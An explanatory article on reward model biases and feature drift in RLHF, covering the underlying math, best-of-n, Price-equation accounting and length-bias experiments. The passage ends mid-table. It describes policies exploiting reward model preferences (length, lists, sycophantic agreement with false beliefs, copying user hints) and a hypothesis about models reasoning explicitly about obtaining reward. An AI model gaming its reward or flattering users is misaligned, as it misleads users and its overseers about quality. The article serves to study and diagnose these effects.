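# Reward model biases and feature drift in optimized language models

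## What are reward model biases and feature drift?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. AI developers use these scores to train chat assistants. A reward model bias is a tendency to score responses higher or lower for some property, such as length or a confident tone, out of proportion to its effect on their quality. Feature drift is the change in that property in the assistant's answers over training. For example, the average answer is longer or more confident than it was before training.

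A reward model's bias does not always predict how the language model will drift. For example, if a reward model gives extra points for long answers, the language model may or may not learn to write them. "Gives extra points for long answers" can also mean several things, and these can differ when measured.

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) splits RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to it, then optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores.

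### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The labels don't have to come from paid annotators. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets. The first had about 19,600 human-labelled comparisons of answers to open questions. The second had 100,000 pairs from StackExchange forums, where the label was based on upvotes. The third had 40,000 dialogue pairs that a language model generated from prompts asking for a better or a worse answer.

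To turn such labels into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, where $y_c$ is the response the judge chose and $y_r$ is the one the judge rejected. Lambert explains that the network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into a single number.

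The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. A 7 for a poem and a 3 for tax advice therefore don't show that the poem is better, and a sensible measurement compares responses to the same prompt.

The formula also doesn't include the annotators' reasons, so if the winning answers contain more lists than the losing ones, the network can lower its loss by giving answers with lists higher scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 training pairs from a dataset used to train many open reward models. Where only one of the two answers used list formatting, annotators had picked that answer 65.5% of the time. The lists may have helped, or more careful writers may also have liked lists, but the label is the same in both cases.

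### Two ways to optimize against the score

The language model under optimization is the policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$: for each prompt, a probability for every possible response. Optimization starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the instruction-following model from the first step of RLHF. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

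The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when the policy often writes things that the reference policy would hardly ever write. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger $\beta$ means weaker optimization. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use $\beta$ for the inverse, so their $\beta$ grows with optimization strength.) Without a constraint like this, a policy can end up producing high-scoring nonsense. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include the penalty, according to Lambert, although many developers switch it off when they train on problems with checkable answers.

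The experiments on drift repeatedly use three algorithms for this job. Each samples responses from the policy, scores them, and makes those that beat some baseline more probable and the rest less probable.

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network to predict the reward, uses that prediction as the baseline, and caps how far one update can push a response's probability.
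- **RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average reward of the others.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) also compares responses within a group, but divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's cap.

The division in GRPO cancels differences in the scale of reward model scores. Under RLOO, a reward model whose scores are more spread out moves the policy faster, as a higher learning rate would.

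Best-of-n sampling involves no training. For each prompt, the developer draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected responses form a new distribution with its own average length, share of lists, and other features. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) drew 256 responses per prompt, which puts the selected responses at most about 4.5 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy. They ran best-of-n alongside reinforcement learning because selection can only return responses that the reference policy already produces occasionally, so it shows which features the reward model scores highly before the policy has learned to exploit them.

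### Features and their drift

A feature is any property of a response that can be expressed as a number. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) defines it as a function $f(x,y)$ of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Examples include length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the number of headers, and whether the response closes with a summary (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). Less clear-cut properties need a judge. Shapira and colleagues rate agreement from 0 to 1 by how strongly a response endorses the view in the user's message, and count agreement as sycophancy when that view is false.

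Feature drift is then a difference of two averages:

$$\Delta f \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[f(x,y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}[f(x,y)]$$

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on models with seven billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. On open questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, a drift of 130. It grew from 203 to 257 on technical forum questions and from 59 to 94 in dialogue.

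Researchers measure drift against different baselines. Lamparth and colleagues use "drift" for the gap between two optimized policies, one trained on the original reward and one on a version with a bias removed. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise compares each policy with a counterpart trained on a placebo reward model. These comparisons isolate the effect of changing the reward model but do not give the total distance from the reference policy, and neither measurement is much use for estimating the other.

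### When a preference counts as a bias

Some answers are longer because they contain more, and a reward model should score those answers higher. A preference for a feature such as length becomes a bias when the feature raises the score without a matching gain in quality, so showing bias requires an independent measure of quality.

Human judgement is the obvious standard for deciding whether a reward model's preference is a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated a single feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. The models in the study chose the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people mostly chose it too, so the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vague claims, the disagreement exceeded 50%. How strongly a reward model favours a feature is therefore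 a poor guide to how biased it is.

Another option is to hold quality fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took grade-school maths problems and prepared a concise correct solution, a padded correct solution nearly three times as long, and a wrong one. An unbiased reward model should rank the two correct solutions above the wrong one equally often, but none of the five they tested did. An older model favoured the padded solutions, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to reduce length bias, penalised padding so heavily that short wrong answers could outscore long correct ones.

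Both approaches are hard to apply to thousands of open-ended answers, so many experiments use a stronger judge in place of people. The score being optimized is the proxy reward, and the stronger judge's score is the gold reward. In the rent-seeking paper, Wang and colleagues put both on a common scale and subtract the gold reward from the proxy reward. They call the difference "rent", after the economists' term for income that isn't backed by a real contribution.

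Comparing proxy reward with gold reward can change which features seem overvalued. The forecasting paper by Wang and colleagues measures the effect of removing formatting from 18,537 responses. Removing headers and bold type lowers the proxy reward by 0.17 standard deviations and the gold reward by 0.31, so the proxy undervalues them, if anything. Removing list markers as well lowers the proxy reward by 0.49 but the gold reward by only 0.22, so the proxy then appears to greatly overvalue the removed formatting.

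The name "gold" overstates the quality of the reward used in the rent-seeking paper, though. That reward is the average of two publicly available reward models, both among the five in which Fein and colleagues found a length bias.

### Three measurements of one preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their features with answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" Their brief answer, ten words long, lists three benefits: a healthier heart, stronger muscles and less stress. Their long answer lists the same benefits in 41 words, adding details about jogging and cortisol. If a reward model scores the long answer higher, there are three common ways to find out whether length itself raises the score.

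**Correlation on static pairs.** This method checks whether longer responses score higher within a fixed set that contains long and short answers to the exercise question and to thousands of others. It requires no rewriting and no access to the policy. In its simplest form, it subtracts the mean reward of responses without the feature from the mean reward of those with it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that other differences between the responses can produce the gap. If the short answers happen to come from hurried writers who make typos, the long ones will score higher even with a reward model that responds to spelling and not at all to length. Lamparth and colleagues stress that the result depends on the data as much as on the reward model, so the same reward model can show a different reliance on length on a different set of responses. A static set also may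 not resemble what the policy writes later.

**The effect of an edit.** The effect of length can be measured by changing only the length of an answer and seeing how far the score moves. Changing only the length is hard. In the exercise example, the long version also replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification", so part of any change in score may be due to jargon. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. A language model lengthens the brief answer, then shortens the result, and they compare these two rewrites rather than using the original. Changes the rewriter habitually makes, such as correcting typos, affect both versions and cancel out, but only if they are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of length.

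For features that sit on the surface of the text, deletion is cleaner. The counterfactual price of a feature is the average fall in reward when one deletes it from a response and leaves every other character alone:

$$p_f = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y^{-f})\big]$$

where $y^{-f}$ is the response without the feature. Bold type and bullet markers have a price in this sense. Length does not, because nobody can delete the length of the long exercise answer and keep its words.

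**Covariance on policy samples.** Put the exercise question to the policy itself, many times over, and record the length and the reward of each response. Compute how far the two rise together among these responses, do the same for other prompts, and average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big(f(x,y),\, r(x,y)\big)\big]$$

In the forecasting paper, Wang and colleagues estimate such covariances from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. Computing them within each prompt removes the arbitrary offset that the Bradley-Terry formula leaves between prompts. These covariances don't isolate length as a cause any better than a correlation on static pairs does, but they are computed on responses from the policy that is about to change.

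The three measures can give completely different results, as in this invented example. Suppose the policy answers the exercise question in 10 words half the time and in 40 words the other half. Only the 40-word answers recommend thirty minutes a day, and the reward model gives one point for that advice and nothing for length. Padding a 10-word answer therefore has zero effect on its score. In a static set whose long answers mostly ramble, the correlation between length and reward may well be negative. On the policy's own samples, the covariance is positive, at 7.5 word-points. Best-of-2 sampling from this policy would raise the average answer length from 25 words to 32.5, a drift toward length even though the reward model doesn't reward it.

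The covariance can also be zero when the reward model is biased. If the policy always answered in exactly ten words, length would not vary, so the covariance would be zero no matter how many points the reward model gave for padding.

Measuring with an edit comes closest to what people usually mean when they say a reward model prefers something, and static pairs are the easiest to obtain, but neither advantage makes a measurement a good predictor. Which of the three measurements, if any, can a developer use to predict what the optimized policy will write?

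## Why would a reward model's preference change what a policy writes?

Optimization makes some responses more probable and others less probable. If the responses that gain probability contain more bullet points than the ones that lose it, the average number of bullet points goes up. For the KL-penalized objective, an exact formula gives the size of the increase. Of the three ways to measure a preference (correlation on static pairs, the effect of an edit, and covariance on policy samples), only covariance on policy samples is closely related to a term in that formula.

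### The policy that maximizes the objective

Suppose a developer could set the probability of every possible response to a prompt directly, with no network to train. The setting that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_x}, \qquad Z_x = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

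The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by the average factor so that the probabilities still sum to one. This operation is called an exponential tilt.

To see why nothing beats it, divide the response's probability under $\pi^{*}$ by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. The reward is $\beta$ times the sum of this logarithm and $\log Z_x$. Substituting this into the objective for any candidate policy $\pi$ leaves

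$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_x - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against another by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. The arbitrary offset in Bradley-Terry scores cancels against $Z_x$, but their scale matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

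Real training only approximates this optimum. Shapira and colleagues expect PPO to come close when it runs near convergence and the network is flexible enough.

### Drift as a covariance

Call the multiplying factor $w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z_x$. Its average under the reference policy is one. The average of a feature $f$ under the optimum is the average of $w \cdot f$ under the reference policy, and subtracting the old average of $f$ from this leaves a covariance. This is the central identity in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues:

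$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f] = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big(f(x,y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$$

This equation applies to a single prompt and holds for any bounded feature and any positive $\beta$. Averaging it over prompts gives the feature drift $\Delta f$. Responses sampled from the reference policy are in principle enough to compute the right-hand side before training.

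When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the identity simplifies to

$$\Delta f \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}(f, r)\big]$$

Under weak optimization, the drift is roughly the within-prompt covariance between the feature and the reward, divided by the KL coefficient. If this covariance is positive, the feature always increases when optimization is weak enough.

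For a yes/no feature such as "contains bullets", the covariance has a simple form. Let $p$ be the share of reference responses to a prompt that have the feature, and let $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ be the average rewards with and without it. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, r) = p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the share $p$ is one half and is zero when $p$ is zero or one. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the reference policy is confident in its own knowledge and almost never agrees with a user's false belief, $p(1-p)$ is near zero and optimization has very little to amplify.

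### An example with bullet points

A hypothetical policy uses bullets in 30% of its answers to a prompt. The reward model scores every bulleted answer 1.2 and every plain one 0.8. The covariance between bullet use and reward is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.084$.

At $\beta = 0.5$, the first-order estimate of the drift is $0.084 / 0.5 = 0.168$, which would raise the share of bulleted answers from 30% to about 47%. To get the exact share, we multiply the starting odds of 3 to 7 by the tilt, $e^{0.4/0.5} \approx 2.23$. The result is about 49%, close to the first-order estimate.

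The approximation fails at $\beta = 0.1$, where it gives a drift of 0.84 and therefore a share of 114%, which is impossible. The exact share is about 96%.

The trouble is that the covariance changes as the policy moves. Shapira and colleagues prove a lemma that makes this precise. Write $t = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization and $\pi_t$ for the optimum at that strength. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(f, r)$$

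As $\beta$ increases, the feature's average changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. The first-order estimate uses the starting covariance throughout. In the example, the covariance rises from 0.084 to about 0.10 as the share of answers with bullets approaches one half, so the estimate at $\beta = 0.5$ is slightly low. The covariance falls to about 0.016 by the time 96% of answers have bullets, because hardly any plain answers are left to lose probability.

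### Best-of-n follows ranks

Best-of-n sampling also reweights the reference policy, with a different factor. Let $U_x(y)$ be the reward quantile of a response, meaning the chance that a fresh draw from the reference policy scores no higher. A response wins if the other $n-1$ draws all score below it, which happens with probability $U_x(y)^{n-1}$, and it could have been any of the $n$ draws. The factor is therefore $n\,U_x(y)^{n-1}$, and Shapira and colleagues obtain

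$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}n}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big(f(x,y),\, U_x(y)^{\,n-1}\big)$$

The proof assumes that there is always a single highest score, but in the bullet example all bulleted answers tie. Direct counting gives the right result for best-of-4. The selected answer is plain only if all four draws are plain, which has probability $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, so the share of bulleted answers rises to 76%. Putting the tied scores into the identity gives 85% instead. Adding a tiny random number to each score breaks the ties, and the identity then gives 76% as well. Scores from real reward models are rarely equal, although a policy that gives very short answers will sometimes draw the same answer twice, which creates a tie.

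Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. If bulleted answers scored 0.801 instead of 1.2, best-of-4 would still raise their share to 76%, while the KL optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ would leave it at 30%.

Noise from other features has the opposite effect. Suppose the average scores stay at 1.2 and 0.8, but differences in accuracy, tone and so on spread each group's scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Best-of-2 then raises the share of bulleted answers to only 35%, instead of 51% without the spread. The KL optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ stays at 49%, because equal spread multiplies both groups' average factors by the same amount. A developer who uses best-of-n as a quick preview of reinforcement learning may therefore get the direction of the change right but its size badly wrong. Shapira and colleagues have some evidence that best-of-n gets the direction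 right, since it moved agreement with false beliefs the way the average reward gap predicted.

### Rare high scores can reverse the drift

The difference in average reward between two groups of answers reliably predicts which group the policy will shift toward only when optimization is weak. As $\beta$ falls, $e^{r/\beta}$ gives more weight to the highest scores, and the group with the higher average may not have the highest-scoring answers.

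Shapira and colleagues construct a case where responses with a particular feature always score 1. Responses without it usually score 0, but with a small probability $\eta$ they score $R$, which is greater than 1. If $\eta R$ is below 1, the feature has the higher average reward, so weak optimization makes it more common. Strong enough optimization, however, always makes it less common.

We can alter the bullet example in the same way. If 99 out of every 100 plain answers score 0.77 and the other scores 3.77, the average for plain answers is still 0.8, so the reward gap is still 0.4 and the covariance is still 0.084.

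| Optimization | Share with bullets if all plain answers score 0.8 | Share with bullets if one plain answer in 100 scores 3.77 |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 30% | 30% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 39% | 36% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 49% | 17% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 96% | about 0% |
| Best-of-4 | 76% | 74% |
| Best-of-16 | over 99% | 89% |
| Best-of-256 | about 100% | 17% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the exceptional plain answers go from 0.7% of the policy's output to about 67%. The increase is the same whether they are brilliant or are nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. Under best-of-n, the reversal happens only at large n, because the samples must include an exceptional answer before it can be selected.

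The high scores don't have to be that extreme. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for plain answers and 0.8 for bulleted ones, the KL optimum has fewer bullets than the reference policy once $\beta$ is below 0.45. So a small difference in spread can outweigh a clear difference in averages. Shapira and colleagues also plotted real reward scores for agreeing and correcting answers, and found the two distributions were skewed differently.

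Training can reinforce an exceptional answer only if the policy has sampled it. The exact formula describes where optimization would end up with unlimited sampling, but an actual run may stop long before the reversal.

### A single training step

Reinforcement learning doesn't jump to the optimum. It makes hundreds or thousands of small updates, and the same covariance form holds for each of them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it by treating responses as members of a population. Let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which one update changes a response's probability:

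$$\omega_t(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

The average of $\omega_t$ under the old policy is one, and the new average of a feature is the old policy's average of $\omega_t$ times the feature. If the feature's value for a given response could itself change from $f_t$ to $f_{t+1}$, there is a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[f_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_{t}[f_t] = \mathrm{Cov}_{t}(\omega_t, f_t) + \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\omega_t\,(f_{t+1} - f_t)\big]$$

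This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The first term measures selection and the second measures transmission. For features of the text, the second term is zero, because a given answer has the same number of bullets whichever checkpoint wrote it. The term can be nonzero for features inside the network, because training may change how the model represents a concept.

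The covariance is also within-prompt. An update changes the probabilities of responses but not the frequencies of prompts, so $\omega_t$ has a mean of one for each prompt, and differences between prompts contribute nothing to the covariance.

The two earlier identities are special cases. Setting $\omega$ to $e^{r/\beta}/Z_x$ gives the drift of the KL optimum, and setting it to $n\,U^{n-1}$ gives the drift of best-of-n.

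The Price equation rearranges the definition of an average and holds regardless of why probabilities changed, so no experiment could refute it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, calls it a notational description of change. The empirical question is how closely $\omega$ follows the reward. Frank notes that other forces can keep a population from moving in the direction that performance alone would favour, in which case $\omega$ still describes the change that occurred but no longer matches performance.

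The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an approximate rule for GRPO, in which the log-odds of a behaviour rise at a rate that depends on how common the behaviour already is and how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. For reward itself, the rule predicts that the average rises in proportion to its within-group standard deviation. This is consistent with the lemma above, where setting $f = r$ gives reward growth equal to the variance of reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The rule predicted reward reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains across 318 runs, but reward is easier to predict than a feature that only correlates with it.

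### Features that come along with the reward

A feature can become more common without being rewarded itself if high-scoring responses happen to have more of it, as with length in the exercise example. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking and compare it to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

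Soubki and colleagues' cleanest demonstration uses a table of probabilities in place of a language model. The table covers 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each, all equally likely at the start. Each action has a hidden quality, which determines how often it earns a reward of one, and some actions also have an arbitrary trait that never affects the reward. They varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, then ran 2,000 GRPO updates. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, although rewards followed the same course in every case.

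The Price equation matched these curves exactly, as it must for a finite table, so the match is only a check on the code. The informative result is that a trait with no influence on reward changed so predictably.

Hitchhiking affects what a developer can hope to achieve by correcting a reward model. The reward gap between bulleted and plain answers has two parts:

$$\bar r_1 - \bar r_0 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y^{-f}) \mid f = 1\big]}_{\text{counterfactual price}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y^{-f}) \mid f=1\big] - \bar r_0}_{\text{what comes along with bullets}}$$

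Suppose that deleting the bullets lowers an answer's score by 0.1 points, and the other 0.3 points of the gap arise because answers with bullets also tend to be more thorough. If the developer retrains the reward model until deleting bullets no longer changes the score, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.3. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimized policy then uses bullets in 44% of its answers instead of 49%, so removing the preference leaves most of the drift in place.

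Conversely, a policy can drift away from bullets even when the reward model favors them, if the policy uses bullets mainly in its weaker answers.

### Features that never appear

If no action in the table has the trait, training can't make it more common. This also follows from the formulas, because a trait that never varies has zero covariance with everything.

Few features are completely absent, though, because language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability. If bullets appeared in one answer out of a thousand, the KL optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply their odds by about 55 and raise their share to 5%. The practical limit is whether the feature appears in the responses sampled during training. One of the language model runs described below used 12,800 responses in total, so a feature present in one response per million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing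 at least once.

This limits what a test of the reward model alone can reveal. A tester might write a bizarre response and find that the reward model scores it highly, but that reveals nothing about the policy's next few hundred updates if the policy doesn't write anything like it yet.

### Tests on language models

Soubki and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B". The reward was one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. They varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and added a control without hints. Each run lasted 100 updates.

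The test of whether the model had learned to follow hints used 512 separate questions, each asked twice with a different wrong hint. The score is how much more often the model picked a wrong option when the user had suggested it. It is 0 for a model that ignores hints and 1 for a model that always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up copying almost every wrong hint in the test. When training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, changing the hint ended up having almost no effect. The average reward for copying explains this difference. For a model that otherwise guesses, copying a right hint earns one point more than choosing another answer, and copying a wrong hint earns a third of a point less. These effects cancel if hints are right 25% of the time, but copying gains a third of a point on average if they are right half the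 time.

"Hitchhiking" is a slightly odd name for this result, because copying the hint is how these models got their training questions right, whereas the trait in the table didn't increase reward.

The experiment also shows a limitation of the formulas for the KL optimum, which treat each prompt separately. Every hint in the test was wrong, so copying it could never have earned a reward. The covariance between copying and correctness on those prompts was negative, or zero if the model never answered correctly, so optimizing for each prompt separately could not have increased copying. The trained models copied anyway, because a network uses the same weights for all prompts and these weights had adapted to prompts where copying increased reward on average. A developer who wants to predict drift from a covariance therefore needs to measure it on prompts that resemble the training prompts, even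 if the concern is about behaviour on other prompts.

The mix of training prompts may matter for the same reason. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, describes a toy model of training in which a policy sometimes reasons explicitly about how to get reward. In the model, this reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The post presents this as a hypothesis about real systems.

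In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base as they trained it on grade-school maths problems for 20 updates, again rewarding only correct answers. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate components. Before training, they picked the five components that correlated most positively with correct answers, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which forces the transmission term to zero.

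Components positively correlated with reward generally became more active, negatively correlated ones became less active, and neutral ones stayed roughly the same. The correlation at the start of training therefore indicated the direction of drift, though the size and path of the drift varied between components. Most of the movement happened within the first three to five updates, while the model kept getting better at maths. A covariance measured at the start of training would not have predicted that plateau.

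Training on mathematical reasoning can also change formatting. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the main effect of such training was a higher rate of a few formatting tokens, such as step breaks and answer delimiters. These tokens may accompany correct answers without contributing to them, or breaking a solution into steps may help the model reach the right answer. The increase alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

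### Accounting for drift and forecasting it

The Price equation estimates that Soubki and colleagues report look like very accurate predictions. In the hint experiment, the estimated drift over 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured drift in every condition. For the internal features, estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98.

But the estimate uses $\omega_t$, and computing $\omega_t$ requires the updated policy, so the drift has already happened by then. Soubki and colleagues sampled responses from one checkpoint, computed the probability of those same responses under the next checkpoint, and took the covariance of the ratio with the feature. They are clear that the method works after the fact, and they describe it as accounting. The close match confirms that a modest number of samples is enough for this accounting on a language model. It isn't evidence that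 reward predicts drift, because the calculation doesn't use the reward.

Accounting still helps explain why a feature changed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework with a similar aim, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause of a misaligned trait.

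A forecast needs a rule that gives $\omega$ from information available before the update, and a way to predict how the covariance will change. Under the exponential tilt, the covariance between a feature and the reward changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big[(f - \bar f)(r - \bar r)^2\big]$, where the bars denote averages under $\pi_t$. The rate of change of that quantity depends on a still more complicated one, and so on without end. Physicists face the same problem with turbulent fluids, and they end the chain with an assumption called a closure. Soubki and colleagues suggest looking for a closure here.

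The exponential tilt avoids the chain by directly describing the policy at the end of training. It assumes that the optimizer converges and that the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt independently. The second assumption clearly fails in the hint experiment.

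## How much of the gain in reward comes from longer answers?

Length is easy to count, and researchers have tracked its drift for longer than that of most other features. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues did three PPO runs, all of which lengthened the average answer. On two of their three datasets, most of the gain in reward came with a shift to longer answers, though it is harder to establish whether length caused the gain.

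The datasets were WebGPT (open questions with human labels), Stack (technical forum questions labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). All the policies were versions of Llama-7B, trained for 150 to 200 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.04.

To measure how strongly each reward model's scores correlate with length, Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt, computed the correlation between length and score among the eight, and averaged over prompts. This is essentially the within-prompt covariance, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The average was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack.

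The preference labels favour length much less than the reward models do. Always picking the longer answer matches the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. WebGPT's reward model favours length the most of the three, even though its labels favour it the least.

Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason by following individual preference pairs through five passes of reward model training. On most pairs, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the preferred answer in the data.

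### Comparing answers of similar length

If PPO improves answers in ways unrelated to length, a 100-token answer should score higher after training than a 100-token answer did before. Singhal and colleagues sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide, took the change in average reward within each bucket, and averaged these changes:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

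Here $w_b$ is the share of all outputs, pooled from before and after training, that fall in bucket $b$. Dividing by the total gain in reward gives the fraction of that gain that isn't due to length. Demographers use a similar calculation to separate a change in death rates from a change in the age of the population.

| Dataset | Correlation of length and reward | Total gain in reward | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Share with KL coefficient tripled |
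|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks. PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length buckets held outputs from both before and after training, and only those buckets allow a comparison. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL coefficient of 0.12, which kept WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15%, which is still small.

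Another explanation for the high share on Stack is the generation limit. It was 256 tokens, and the reference policy already averaged 203, so there was little room to gain reward by writing more.

A deeper problem with reading these shares as causes is that the method counts gains from anything that accompanies length as gains from length. In the invented exercise example, only the 40-word answers earn a point, for their advice. Optimization makes these answers more common but doesn't change the average reward at each length. The method therefore puts the non-length share at 0%, even though the whole gain came from the advice.

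Even if a large share of the gain in reward didn't come from longer answers, that wouldn't prove that quality improved, because a policy could raise its reward by adding bold type to answers of the same length.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues also ran PPO with a reward based only on length instead of a reward model. The reward was $1 - |\ell/L - 1|$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $L$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. As a second baseline, they drew eight answers from the reference policy and kept the longest.

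Simulated annotators, built by prompting OpenAI models, compared the results with ordinary answers from the reference policy. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. Average lengths are in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
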